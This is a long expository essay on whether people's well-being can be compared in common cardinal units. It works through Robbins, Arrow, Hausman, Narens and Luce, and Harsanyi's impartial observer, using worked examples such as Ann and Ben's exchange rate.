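# Comparing Well-Being Across People: Cardinal Units and the Limits of Precision

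## What it means to compare two people's well-being in units

An interpersonal comparison of well-being is a judgment about how one person's welfare, or a change in it, compares with another's. Economists and moral philosophers care about these comparisons because nearly every policy helps some people and harms others, and adding up the gains and losses requires a common unit. People also make such comparisons constantly without any theory. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, begins with somebody who cannot use a ticket to a Mozart concert and wants to give it to the friend who would enjoy it most. *Remarks on interpersonal utility theory* (1974) opens with the choice of which can of soup to heat for two children's lunch. Adam loves clams and finds tomatoes repulsive, while Eve is moderately fond of tomato soup and indifferent to clam chowder. Most people would open the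 chowder because they judge that Adam gains more from it than Eve loses.

The claim that Adam gains four times as much as another person is much stronger than the claim that he gains more, though both compare amounts across two minds. Writers have long disagreed about whether anything could make the stronger claim true. In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins denied that there is any way to compare two people's satisfactions. Others think that a rule or a theory can supply the unit, or that the smallest difference a person can perceive will serve as one. Still others accept only rough comparisons. A more practical worry is that measurement error makes precision useless beyond some point, whichever philosophical view is right.

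### Order and distance for one person

In this literature, utility is a number attached to an outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that are better for a person. If the numbers show only the order in which the person ranks the outcomes, the utility is ordinal, and any other numbers in the same order would do equally well. Ordinal utilities are therefore useless for arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with two gambles, each an even chance between two outcomes. The first gamble's outcomes have utilities 2 and 4, and the second's have 0 and 5, so the first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But replacing the 5 with 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order and raises the second gamble's average to 5, which is higher than the first's.

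With cardinal utility, the differences between the numbers are meaningful as well as their order. The usual way to measure it, developed by Frank Ramsey and then by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is to look at a person's choices between lotteries. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. To find where Bangkok falls between the other two, we offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as its prizes, and vary the chance of Cardiff until she no longer minds which she gets. If that chance is three quarters, and we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then Bangkok gets 0.75, which is the average utility of the lottery (¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1).

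The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. We could multiply each number by 4 and add 1, which puts Amsterdam at 1, Bangkok at 4 and Cardiff at 5, and the new numbers would describe her preferences exactly as well as the old ones. Any positive multiplier and any added constant would work too, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are both legitimate scales of temperature. These changes preserve the ratios between differences, so the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on either set of numbers.

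Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the method works for anyone whose preferences meet four conditions:

- She can compare any two lotteries (completeness).
- If she likes B at least as well as A, and C at least as well as B, she likes C at least as well as A (transitivity).
- For any three outcomes in order of preference, some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the middle one (continuity).
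- If she likes B at least as well as A, she still does when each becomes one prize in otherwise identical lotteries (independence).

Real people often break the last condition. In a famous case from the French economist Maurice Allais, many people choose a sure $2,400 over a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. If a 66% chance of $2,400 is replaced with a 66% chance of nothing in both options, the choice is between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many of the same people switch to the larger prize. No assignment of utilities gives the chosen option the higher average utility in both cases, so strictly speaking the construction yields no cardinal scale for these people.

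Even when the method works, there is doubt about what the numbers mean. According to Harsanyi, Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls objected that lottery-based utilities merely express attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi rejects the objection, but it has force. The traveller might insist on a three-quarters chance of Cardiff because Bangkok is nearly as good, or because she hates to gamble, and her choices don't show which. Reading 0.75 as a measure of how good Bangkok is for her, and not only of what she would choose, requires a further assumption about how caution and value relate.

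Even if both problems were solved, each person's numbers would still be on a separate scale. Two travellers might rank the cities the same way and both settle on three quarters, yet the options could range from living hell to a dream come true for one and from bad to quite bad for the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to show that two people can have identical preferences over every lottery but very different stakes.

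### Levels, units and what a sum requires

We can compare two people's levels of well-being or the changes in them. A level comparison is a claim that one person is at least as well off as another, for example that Ann in her present flat is at least as well off as Ben in his. A unit comparison is a claim about how one person's gain or loss compares with another's. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, gives it an exact form, in which the ratio of Ann's gain or loss to Ben's is a particular number.

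The kind of comparison needed depends on the moral principle. A principle that ranks societies by how well off their worst-off member is, as one version of Rawls's theory does, needs level comparisons to identify that member. Utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, needs only unit comparisons.

For example, policy A gives Ann a gain of 3 and Ben nothing, while policy B gives Ben a gain of 2 and Ann nothing. Each person's gains are measured on a cardinal scale of the kind just described, with the present situation at zero. The first row of the table shows each policy's total on these scales. Each of the other rows shows the totals after a change to Ben's scale, where the new scale describes his preferences just as well.

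| Ben's scale | Policy A (Ann + Ben) | Policy B (Ann + Ben) | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 2 = 2 | A, by 1 |
| Doubled | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 4 = 4 | B, by 1 |
| 10 added throughout | 3 + 10 = 13 | 0 + 12 = 12 | A, by 1 |

Doubling Ben's scale reverses the verdict, although nothing about Ben has changed. Adding 10 to it does nothing, because the 10 turns up in both totals and cancels when one subtracts them. So a sum needs a common unit but not a common zero point. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the ranking survives if everyone's scale has the same multiplier, while each person may have a separate added constant. (The cancelling does depend on the same people existing under both policies. Where a policy changes how many people there will be, an extra person brings an extra constant to one total only, and the choice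 of zero begins to matter.)

Comparing the policies still requires an exchange rate, *k*, which is the number of Ann's units equal to one of Ben's. In a case like this, disputes about common units are disputes about the value of *k*. Policy A is worth 3 of Ann's units and policy B is worth 2*k*, so A is better if *k* is below 1.5 and B is better if *k* is above 1.5.

Doubling Ben's number could describe the same gain in units half the size, or a gain twice as large. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, points out that the doubled figure is ambiguous because no unique number represents a person's well-being, just as no unique number represents a person's mass. Physicists avoid this ambiguity by always giving a reference, such as the kilogram, with the number. JCGM's *International vocabulary of metrology* (2012), the standard dictionary of measurement science, defines the value of a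 quantity as a number and a reference together, so 5.7 kg and 5,700 g are the same value in two forms. "Ben gains 2" has no such reference yet. Anyone who thinks Ben's gain has a definite size compared with Ann's thinks that such a reference exists, or at least that there is a good reason for choosing one.

Harsanyi works out how level and unit comparisons constrain each other. Someone who believes only in ordinal utility can accept level comparisons but not unit comparisons. If Ann's gains can be compared with Ben's, then any two of Ann's gains can be compared with each other through Ben's, which gives Ann a cardinal scale. Someone who believes in cardinal utility and accepts exact level comparisons must also accept unit comparisons. Suppose Ann and Ben are exactly as well off as each other on a good day, and also on a bad day. The step from bad day to good day is then the same size for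 both, which fixes the conversion between their units over the whole scale, as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Accepting unit comparisons does not require accepting level comparisons, since two people's gains could be comparable even if their starting points were not.

### Preference, feeling and a broader good

So far "well-being" has stood for whatever the numbers measure, but writers mean at least three things by it. On the preference-satisfaction view, a person's well-being is the extent to which the world is as she prefers. On a second view, it is a matter of feeling, either pleasure and pain or happiness more generally. On a third, it is a broader good made up of things such as health, knowledge or friendship, which are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them.

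A person's well-being can differ depending on whether it is judged by satisfied desires, by feelings, or by some broader good. A father hopes that his estranged daughter will prosper abroad. She does, but he never hears of it. He got what he wanted, but it made no difference to how he felt. Whether her success is part of his broader good depends on what one counts as part of a good life.

The choice matters for units because the two views differ in what counts as direct evidence. Lotteries reveal preferences, so they are direct evidence of well-being on the preference view but only indirect evidence on the feeling view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges comparisons of felt well-being harder to justify than the other two kinds, since only the person who has a feeling experiences it. List confines his argument to felt well-being, and notes that Daniel Hausman allowed comparisons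 only on the preference reading. Ng (1997) argues in *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability* that modern economists have a professional bias. In his view, they strongly favour preference over happiness and ordinal over cardinal measures, and they resist comparisons between people. He defends the opposite position on all three.

Subjective well-being, meaning people's own reports of their happiness or satisfaction with life, is best treated as evidence of well-being rather than as a fourth kind of it. When Ben answers "7 out of 10", he turns a feeling or a judgment into a number using his own rule. Ann may use a different rule, so their answers might not share a unit even if their feelings did.

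### Error, and the absence of a fact

Measurement error is easy to illustrate with a thermometer. In a room at exactly 20 °C, four readings might be 20.4, 19.7, 20.1 and 19.8. The scatter is random error. Beamex's *Random error*, a glossary entry from an instrument maker, defines it as a single result minus the mean of a large number of measurements of the same value. Because the error in each reading is independent of the others, the errors tend to cancel, and an average of many readings will scatter much less than a single one.

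Suppose the printed scale has slipped, so that every reading is half a degree too high. Averaging does not remove this shared error. If the true temperature were 20 degrees, the average of a thousand readings would be stable at 20.5.

The effect of shared error depends on the comparison. If we use the same slipped thermometer in Ann's house and Ben's, the half-degree error cancels when we subtract one average from the other. If we use a different thermometer in each house, and either could be off by up to half a degree in an unknown direction, the difference between the averages could be wrong by as much as a whole degree. If Ann's house then seems 0.3 degrees warmer, we cannot tell which house is warmer, and more readings from the same two thermometers will not help. The noise floor here is one degree, meaning that below this size we cannot distinguish a real difference from error, however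 much data of the same kind we add.

If a thermometer's scale has slipped, its zero is wrong, but the error cancels when we subtract one of its readings from another. Degree marks printed too close together make the unit wrong, and that error does not cancel, because it inflates every difference the thermometer records. A mistaken exchange rate between two people's well-being is much more like badly spaced marks than a slipped scale, since the unit is what matters when we sum well-being.

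All of this assumes that the room has a true temperature, but it doesn't have one to a thousandth of a degree. It is cooler by the window and warmer near the ceiling, and "the temperature of the room" doesn't specify a spot. Measurement scientists call the resulting spread definitional uncertainty. NPL India, the country's national measurement laboratory, attributes it to the finite amount of detail in the definition of the thing measured. A better thermometer can't reduce it. We could choose a spot, but then the extra digits would come partly from that choice. Philosophers speak of indeterminacy when there is no exact fact to find, as opposed to a fact that nobody knows.

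List warns against inferring indeterminacy from ignorance. He quotes the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who supposed that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another. If all of that person's pleasures and pains were greater in the same ratio, their choices would be the same, and Jevons thought we could never discover the difference. Even if Jevons was right, this shows only that the evidence does not settle the exchange rate between the two people's units. To conclude that there is no exchange rate, we would also have to assume that no fact exists beyond what the evidence could settle. List argues that even then, comparisons would still be possible if there were some non-arbitrary ground for adopting one rate over its rivals.

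People often confuse three questions about Ann and Ben: whether there is a fact about *k*, whether anyone can know it, and how precisely. Someone could accept that there is such a fact but doubt that anyone can know it, for example if they took Jevons's thousandfold difference to be real but undetectable. Harsanyi is more optimistic. He treats a comparison as an estimate of how people's circumstances and psychological make-up together determine their well-being. He expects significant errors from time to time, especially about people from very different cultures, but denies that the possibility of error makes a judgment meaningless.

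The third question can matter less than it seems. If *k* lies between 0.8 and 1.2, policy A is better, and a more precise value would not change that. If the range runs from 1 to 2, it doesn't settle which policy is better, and the reason for its width matters in practice. Better evidence might narrow a range that comes from error, but no survey or experiment will narrow one that comes from indeterminacy, so in that case the choice between the policies has to rest on something else.

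## The view that no common unit exists

Some writers doubt that anybody could ever find an exchange rate between Ann's units and Ben's, and others hold that no such rate exists. The usual starting point is William Stanley Jevons, who imagined one mind a thousand times more susceptible than another and concluded in 1871 that every mind is "inscrutable to every other mind". In a less often quoted part of the passage, which Levy and Peart (2016) reprint in full in *The Inscrutability of the Mind*, Jevons said he thought economists would have no use for the comparison even if they could make it. He reasoned that each person weighs only his own motives against each other, and other people affect him only as part of the outside world, so we can explain what he does without knowing how his feelings compare with theirs.

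### What Robbins denied and what he allowed

Robbins (1932) used similar doubts to challenge a popular argument for redistribution in his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*. The argument starts from the law of diminishing marginal utility, which says that the more someone has of a thing, the less she values one more unit of it. The law seems to imply that a pound of income is worth less to a rich man than to a poor one. Moving the pound from the rich man to the poor one would then raise total utility, provided production doesn't suffer. Robbins thought most English economists took this for granted.

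Robbins objected to using the law of diminishing marginal utility to compare different people. The law concerns how much a person's thousandth pound is worth to her compared with her ten-thousandth, and has no bearing on what either is worth to somebody else. He accepted comparisons of the order in which two people rank things. If a buyer would rather have a loaf than sixpence, and the baker would rather have the sixpence, those rankings explain why they trade, and we don't need to know which of them gets more satisfaction.

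Robbins supported the distinction by asking how we could settle disagreements. If we disagree about whether A prefers one thing to another, we can ask him, or offer him the choice and see which he takes. Suppose we disagree instead about how A's satisfaction from £1,000 a year compares with B's from £2,000. Asking them won't help if each claims to get more satisfaction. A test of their blood would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction", and neither man can look into the other's mind.

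Robbins accepted that people assume comparability all the time. He wrote that Western democracies agree, for purposes of public finance, to treat people in similar circumstances as equally capable of satisfaction. He took this to be a convention, because other societies make other assumptions. A member of a high caste might insist that his caste gets ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as a lower caste does. We could call his view hateful and warn that it leads to civil strife, but we could not show that it was false.

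Robbins objected only to presenting comparisons of well-being as results of economic science. On this view, economics alone cannot show that a graduated income tax does less harm than a flat poll tax. He added that even a proven rise in total satisfaction would not show that a policy ought to go ahead, since that takes a further moral premise. He called the comparisons "essentially normative" and thought that equal treatment could be defended on grounds of convenience or moral obligation. He firmly believed that modern societies which assume anything else are unstable. He also wanted economists to think hard about ethics, remarking that botanists may have views on the layout of gardens although botany is not aesthetics.

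Robbins was still explaining his position in 1938, in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a reply to the economist Roy Harrod. One of his aims was to show how little their differences mattered in practice. An article on Mises Wire, an outlet for the Austrian school of economics, points out that Robbins did not dismiss comparisons as meaningless in that paper, although readers often attribute that view to him.

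Robbins's case is fairly strong as an argument about evidence. It is weaker as an argument that comparisons rest on convention, because societies have also disagreed about the causes of disease, which are not a matter of convention. It also doesn't show that the exchange rate has no value. If A and B each claim to be more satisfied and we can't tell who is right, one of them may still be right.

### How Arrow's framework excludes comparisons

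In 1951 Kenneth Arrow adopted the view that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" (quoted in List) and excluded such comparisons from the mathematics of social choice. He asked whether any rule could combine individual rankings of the options into a ranking for society while meeting four conditions. The rule must work for every possible combination of individual rankings. If everybody is better off with one option than another, society must rank it higher. The social ranking of two options must depend only on how individuals rank those two, which Arrow called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Finally, there must be no dictator whose strict preferences always become society's.

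Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions when there are three or more options. List's version of the theorem starts from utilities, which makes it easy to see where it rules out comparisons between people. If two sets of utilities contain the same information, the rule must produce the same social ranking from both. When utilities are ordinal and not comparable, we can stretch or shift one person's numbers without changing the information, as long as we keep them in the same order.

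This requirement rules out adding up utilities, because doubling Ben's numbers changes the better policy from A (3 for Ann, 0 for Ben) to B (0 for Ann, 2 for Ben). It also rules out a principle that looks only at the worst-off person. With the original numbers, the worst-off person has 0 under either policy. If we add 10 to Ben's numbers, Ann is the worst off under both policies, and A is better because it gives her 3 rather than 0. If we add 10 to Ann's numbers instead, Ben is the worst off under both, and B is better because it gives him 2 rather than 0.

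The table, drawn from a longer one by List, shows what happens as more information becomes available. The shared zero line in its last row is a point that means the same for everyone, such as the border between pleasure and pain.

| Information in the utilities | Can a rule meet Arrow's conditions? |
|---|---|
| Each person's order | No |
| Each person's cardinal scale | No |
| Order, with comparable levels | Yes |
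| Cardinal scales, with comparable units | Yes |
| Order, with a shared zero line | Yes |

Cardinal utility makes no difference on its own. The impossibility disappears only when some kind of comparison between people comes in.

The independence condition also rules out judging the strength of a preference by how many options are ranked between two others. Suppose Ann ranks x just above y, while Ben ranks y above x with eight other options in between. The eight options might suggest that Ben's preference is stronger, but independence forbids using them because it treats them as irrelevant to the choice between x and y. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) blames the condition on logical positivism, a philosophy that treated claims as meaningless unless someone could verify them. It argues that positivism also led economists to read Arrow's theorem as a disturbing paradox, and that many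 gave up on the theory of social welfare as a result.

Arrow's theorem assumes that there is no common unit, so it is not evidence against one. It shows that anyone who accepts its four conditions and still wants a rule has to find something comparable between people.

### Hausman on positions in a ranking

Daniel Hausman did argue that there is no fact to find, in an article in *Mind* in 1995, though only on the assumption that well-being is the satisfaction of preferences. Weintraub, in a critical note of 1996 that shares the article's title, *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, sets out his argument as three theses:

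1. The only way to compare how well satisfied two people's preferences are is to put everybody's worst outcome at 0 and everybody's best at 1 (the zero-one rule).
2. That rule is unfair.
3. A conception of well-being is untenable if it does not permit ethically acceptable comparisons.

If all three are true, well-being cannot be preference satisfaction.

Most of Hausman's argument concerns the zero-one thesis. According to a summary that Grilo (2026) posted and Hausman judged accurate, Hausman begins by taking literally the economists' slogan that utility just represents preference. On this reading, Ann's utility is only the position of the actual world in her ranking of outcomes, not a feeling or a substance that she could have more of than Ben. Asking which of them has the higher utility means asking whether the actual world is higher in her ranking than in his.

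If the rankings are merely ordinal, gains have no size, even within one person's life, so it means nothing to say that one gain is larger than another. Hausman thinks this rules out the utility monster, the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary creature who always gains more utility than anyone else.

An ordinal ranking gives us little basis for comparing levels of well-being between people. It shows which options are higher or lower but not how far apart they are, so the only way to say how high an option stands seems to be to count the options above and below it. That count depends on how the possibilities are divided up, and there is no correct way to divide them. If Ann's flat ranks third and Ben's ranks ninth, the reason might be that Ben lists six seaside towns separately where Ann has the single entry "a flat by the sea". Counting fails completely once we include lotteries. Between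 any outcome and a better one there is a different lottery for every probability, so infinitely many options lie above and below both Ann's flat and Ben's. Hausman adds that even if we could make the count, it would have no moral importance, because it would depend on accidents such as what each person could imagine. The only positions we can compare between people are the top, the bottom and everything in between.

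A cardinal scale does have distances, but we can say how far up the scale someone is only if it has a top and a bottom. Suppose Ann's flat is at 60 on her scale. We can't tell from the number alone whether that is high, since a different zero and unit would turn it into 6 or −500. If the scale has no ends, there are outcomes as far above the flat as we like and others as far below, and the same is true of Ben's position on his scale. If the scale has a top and a bottom, we can express Ann's position as a fraction of the whole. Hausman argues that if both people's scales are bounded, comparing these fractions is the one correct method. This method is called the zero-one rule.

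Arrow had suggested another way to compare well-being, by asking whether one would prefer to be Ann in her situation or Ben in his. Hausman replies that whether Ann is better off than Ben can't depend on what somebody happens to prefer. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) treat interpersonal comparisons as an important objection to preference theories and examine whether preferences of the kind Arrow described can answer it.

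Hausman blames the preference view and does not conclude that people should stop comparing well-being. He argues that comparison is too deeply involved in benevolence and justice to give up, and that the comparisons the zero-one rule delivers are implausible. Under that rule, someone who can imagine great bliss comes out worse off than a less imaginative neighbour in the same circumstances, because the top of her scale is much further away. Hausman also sees little reason to think that everyday comparisons are about preference satisfaction. (List's description of his position fits the result about bounded scales, but Hausman's larger conclusion is the opposite.) He agrees with Robbins that ordinal comparisons are impossible, but he doesn't think the reason is the privacy of minds or the role of value judgments.

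Other objections to the preference view do not concern comparison. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, point out that people's preferences are not always self-interested, and that false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them. Hausman (2012) argues in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare* that even informed and rational preferences should be treated as evidence of well-being, not as what constitutes it.

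Weintraub rejects Hausman's case for the zero-one thesis. She also argues that if a theory of well-being must permit acceptable comparisons, the same demand will undermine other plausible conceptions of the good. This second criticism is a problem for Hausman because he needs an alternative to the preference view that meets this demand. If well-being is a feeling, we face Jevons's objection that no one can see into another person's mind. If it consists of goods such as health and friendship, someone has to decide how much friendship makes up for how much illness. Hausman could answer that a fact about feelings is still a fact even if nobody can check it, whereas on the preference view there is no fact to check. That would save his argument, but ethics would then rest on comparisons that we may be unable to make.

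### Missing evidence and missing facts

List's warning against inferring indeterminacy from ignorance relies on the weaker notion of underdetermination. Evidence underdetermines a claim if it is consistent with both the claim and an incompatible rival.

He then considers how much evidence it would take to determine the exchange rate, and deliberately allows a generous amount. Even a complete record of what everyone would choose, including between lotteries, leaves each person with a separate unit. Suppose we also have a brain scanner whose readings rise with the size of a gain and that uses one scale for everyone. Ann's gain and Ben's gain each produce a reading of 30. Equal gains would explain this, but a sceptic can also explain it by multiplying all of Ben's utilities by ten and supposing that his brain converts utility into readings at a tenth of the rate. To rule this out, we have to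 assume that utility produces readings in the same way in everyone. The scanner can't establish that assumption, because we need it to interpret the readings.

List compares this with the philosopher W. V. Quine's puzzle about translation. A speaker of an unknown language says "gavagai" whenever we would say "rabbit". The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and either translation fits everything the speaker does if we adjust the rest of our dictionary enough. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which is right, because he objected on principle to positing facts that nobody could discover. Yet he did not conclude this about physics, where he also believed that all possible evidence fails to decide between rival theories. So even on his view, a lack of decisive evidence isn't enough to show that there is no fact. Anyone who argues from "we can never find the exchange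 rate" to "there is no exchange rate" has to explain why comparing feelings is more like translation than like physics.

### Agreement without a common unit

Couples and old friends often agree about which of them cares more, and they could do so even if no common unit exists. *How We May Have Been Misled into Believing in the Interpersonal Comparability of Utility* (Narens and Luce, 1983) explains how. To compare their utilities, Ann and Ben each need a model of the other's. They will agree about every comparison if one model is the inverse of the other. If Ann's utility is *u* and Ben's is *v*, she might represent his as *g*(*v*), where *g* is any function that rises with *v*, and he might represent hers as *g*⁻¹(*u*), where *g*⁻¹ reverses *g*. Then *u* is greater than *g*(*v*) exactly when *g*⁻¹(*u*) is greater than *v*, so their comparisons always match.

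For example, Ann gains 3 of her units and Ben gains 2 of his. If they both think one of his units is worth two of hers, she compares 3 with 4, he compares 1.5 with 2, and they agree that Ben gains more. If they both think the units are equal, they both compare 3 with 2 and agree that Ann gains more. They agree perfectly either way, although at most one of the two rates could be correct. Narens and Luce also consider a pair who agree about which packages of benefits are best for the two of them jointly, where each judges this by adding. Then *g* can only multiply by one constant and add another, but the multiplier is the exchange rate, and it can still be any positive number.

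*Accommodation dynamics for comparing utilities with others* (Narens and Skyrms, 2017) describes how a couple might reach such an agreement. In its example, Adam does the dishes because he thinks Eve hates it more than he does. If Eve thinks he hates it more, they will both insist on washing up. So they talk, and each moves part of the way towards the other's exchange rate. Narens and Skyrms prove that the two rates will converge if each gap is smaller than the last and its size depends continuously on the size of the last. In one case, Adam closes an eighth of the gap each time and Eve two eighths, which leaves five eighths of the gap after one round and less than 1% after ten.

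The rate they settle on depends on how far each of them moves. Suppose that Ann starts out thinking that one of Ben's units is worth 1 of hers, and Ben thinks that it is worth 2.2. They will settle on 1.4 if Ben always moves twice as far as Ann, and on 1.8 if Ann moves twice as far as Ben. Policy B overtakes policy A at 1.5, so they will both favor A in the first case and B in the second, even though the cases differ only in who concedes more.

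Narens and Luce proposed a test in which three people settle their exchange rates in separate pairs. Suppose Adam and Eve agree to convert Eve's units into Adam's by multiplying by 2, and Adam and Susanne agree to convert Adam's units into Susanne's by multiplying by 2. If there were a true common unit, Eve's units should convert into Susanne's at 4, but Eve and Susanne might have settled on 3. Narens and Luce predicted that such mismatches would be the usual result. Their only evidence was the familiar experience of introducing two friends who ought to get on and don't, which is much weaker evidence than a measured exchange rate. Narens and Skyrms concede that the problem is finding the data, and describe the hypothesis as "still a viable possibility".

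Even good data might not settle the matter. Believers in a common unit expect people to misjudge it, so mismatches would count against it only if they were too large to be ordinary mistakes. A perfect match would be inconclusive too, since three people from the same culture may have picked up the same convention. Adam and Eve might also come to agree by correcting each other's errors about a real rate, as Narens and Skyrms allow. The hypothesis is not evidence against a common unit, though it does show that agreement is poor evidence for one.

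### Everyday success and other minds

The most common reply to the sceptics is that people compare gains every day and seem to do it well. This would not have troubled Robbins, who granted that people make such comparisons. Someone can compare gains, as when giving a present, without making a scientific claim. Levy and Peart give the example of Philip Wicksteed, an economist who shared Jevons's doubts about the scientific standing of comparisons, though the people in his own models make them easily.

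The reply has force only if everyday comparisons are accurate as well as common. When a man gives up something because it means more to his wife, and she confirms that it does, Narens and Luce can explain their agreement without a common unit. The philosopher Alvin Goldman held that people compare by simulation, roughly by imagining themselves in the other person's place, and that this method is reliable. Rossi re-examines its reliability in *Simulation theory and interpersonal utility comparisons reconsidered*. We could check it directly only if we had another measure of how strongly the other person feels, and the sceptic says we have none.

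Some successful comparisons, however, do not seem to depend on a private convention. If one child finds tomatoes repulsive and another merely has no interest in clams, a stranger who has never negotiated an exchange rate with either child could tell that clam soup is the better choice for the two of them. A sceptic can reply that the stranger relies on assumptions shared across the culture, but this is less convincing when the children's feelings differ so much in strength.

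The economist I. M. D. Little made a more aggressive reply, which Narens and Luce quote. He suspected that the sceptics were troubled by a vague doubt about whether other minds exist, and he thought that only denying their existence could justify refusing to compare them. He argued that the behaviour we treat as evidence that a man has a mind is also evidence about the state of that mind, and that if we can say one man is pleased and another miserable, we have already compared them. Little also observed that when we call a man habitually miserable, we mean that he is more miserable than most people, since he can't be habitually more miserable than he usually is.

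This is a good argument against Jevons. Ben's choices are consistent with his feeling everything a thousand times more strongly than Ann, but also with his feeling nothing at all. Someone who dismisses the second possibility as gratuitous should explain why she takes the first seriously. She might answer that people's capacity for pleasure could vary, as their eyesight and hearing do. That is reasonable, but it supports moderate doubt about the exchange rate and hardly makes a factor of a thousand likely.

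Little's examples, though, compare only levels, and only coarsely. We can know that Ben is miserable and Ann is pleased without knowing whether some relief for him is a larger gain than a treat for her, let alone whether the exchange rate is 1.4 or 1.8. His argument also doesn't answer Hausman's, which does not depend on doubt about what other people feel. On the preference view, someone who could read both minds perfectly would find two rankings but no common unit of distance for comparing Ann's position with Ben's.

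## The view that a rule or a theory can supply the unit

Someone who knew all of Ann's and Ben's preferences would still have two separate scales, and several writers have tried to connect them. The economist John Harsanyi used a thought experiment about not knowing who one is. Others stipulate that everyone's scale has the same length, and two economists recently proposed looking for a change in the world that is worth the same to everyone. These methods can yield exact exchange rates between the scales, but the rates often differ from one method to another.

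### Harsanyi's impartial observer

In 1953 Harsanyi asked how a rational observer would rank societies if she had an equal chance of being each of their members. *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons* (Gandjour 2024) describes the model and its later versions. The observer doesn't know who she will be, so she can't favour herself. Each society is a lottery over lives for her, and because her preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, she ranks lotteries by their average utility. If Ann and Ben are a society's only members, its value is half of how good it is to be Ann plus half of how good it is to be Ben, which is their average well-being. When the number of people is fixed, the society with the highest average also has the highest sum.

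The calculation needs one utility function that covers both being Ann and being Ben. Harsanyi writes it as *V*(*A*, *R*), where *A* is a person's circumstances and *R* is a list of the psychological characteristics that explain how much she gets out of them, such as the effects of her genes, education and experience. If *R* accounts for every difference between people's utility functions, *V* is the same for everyone. Harsanyi thought of *V* as a summary of psychological laws, which would make the exchange rate a fact that psychology could in principle discover. He thought our estimates of *V* were good enough for the ordinary pleasures and calamities of life, but that they might fail in other cases. For example, some people claim to greatly enjoy a very esoteric kind of abstract art that he doesn't enjoy, and he may have no way to tell whether they are deceiving themselves.

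The observer makes her estimates by empathy. She imagines living Ben's life with Ben's preferences. Under what Harsanyi called the principle of acceptance, she must go by those preferences even if she thinks something else would be good for him. But taking on Ben's preferences gives her only Ben's scale, and she still has to relate it to Ann's. Harsanyi therefore introduced conversion ratios to "convert all these utility functions into the same common utility unit", as Gandjour quotes him. The ratio between Ann and Ben is the exchange rate *k*, so the observer needs *k* before she can take her average.

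Harsanyi defended such estimates by assuming that an observer with Ben's make-up, in Ben's circumstances, would react as Ben does. He argued that this was the simplest and least arbitrary hypothesis. It is a decent answer to Jevons, since we observe nothing that a thousandfold difference in sensitivity is needed to explain. It helps less in deciding whether *k* is 1.4 or 1.8, because neither figure is simpler.

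### Preferences about being somebody else

If well-being is the satisfaction of preferences, *V* has to come from preferences between being Ann and being Ben, not from a measure of feeling. Arrow suggested preferences of this kind when he spoke of extended sympathy, and philosophers now call them extended preferences. Hausman objects that people might prefer to be Ben because he is noble, even if he isn't better off. Others might prefer to be Ann because they think she is better off, but then they have already made the comparison, so their preference can't be what makes it true.

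Hausman doesn't think psychological laws can supply the unit either. Psychology might explain how an upbringing by the sea produces a taste for clams, but Harsanyi needs a law that takes a person's preferences and the state of the world and gives an amount on a scale not tied to any particular person. We could test such a law only if we already had a measure of feeling or of some broader good, and the preference view excludes both.

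Greaves and Lederman think extended preferences at least make sense. Some philosophers had doubted this, arguing that Ann could not possibly be Ben. Greaves and Lederman compare these preferences with beliefs about oneself. In an example from the philosopher John Perry, a man in a supermarket knows that somebody is spilling sugar, but he straightens the sack in his own cart only when he realises that he is the one making the mess. His new belief is about himself in a way that the old one wasn't, and preferences can be about oneself in the same way. Ann can have preferences about being Ben even though she knows she isn't him, just as a sick person can prefer to be well while knowing that she will stay sick.

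A greater difficulty is that people's extended preferences differ. Harsanyi thought they would agree if we described each life fully enough, including whatever caused the person's tastes. Greaves and Lederman reply with a case from the philosopher John Broome. Olga values understanding more than money, so she wants to be an academic, and Neil has the opposite values and wants to be a banker. Olga, but not Neil, would also rather be an academic who loves academia than a banker who loves money, even when each life includes the upbringing that produces its tastes. Although the descriptions include those causes, whatever shaped Olga's own tastes still influences which life she prefers.

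One might hope to leave such disagreements alone and insist on two modest principles. A person is better off in whichever of her own possible lives she prefers, and one life is better than another if everybody would rather have it. Greaves and Lederman show that these can conflict. Suppose that Olga and Neil could each do either job. Olga would most like to be Neil as an academic, then herself as an academic, then herself as a banker, then Neil as a banker. Neil would most like to be Olga as a banker, then himself as a banker, then himself as an academic, then Olga as an academic. The two principles then imply all of the following:

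- Olga is better off as an academic than as a banker, because she prefers it.
- Olga as a banker is better off than Neil as a banker, because both of them would rather be her.
- Neil is better off as a banker than as an academic, because he prefers it.
- Neil as an academic is better off than Olga as an academic, because both of them would rather be him.

The comparisons go round in a circle, and Olga the academic comes out better off than herself.

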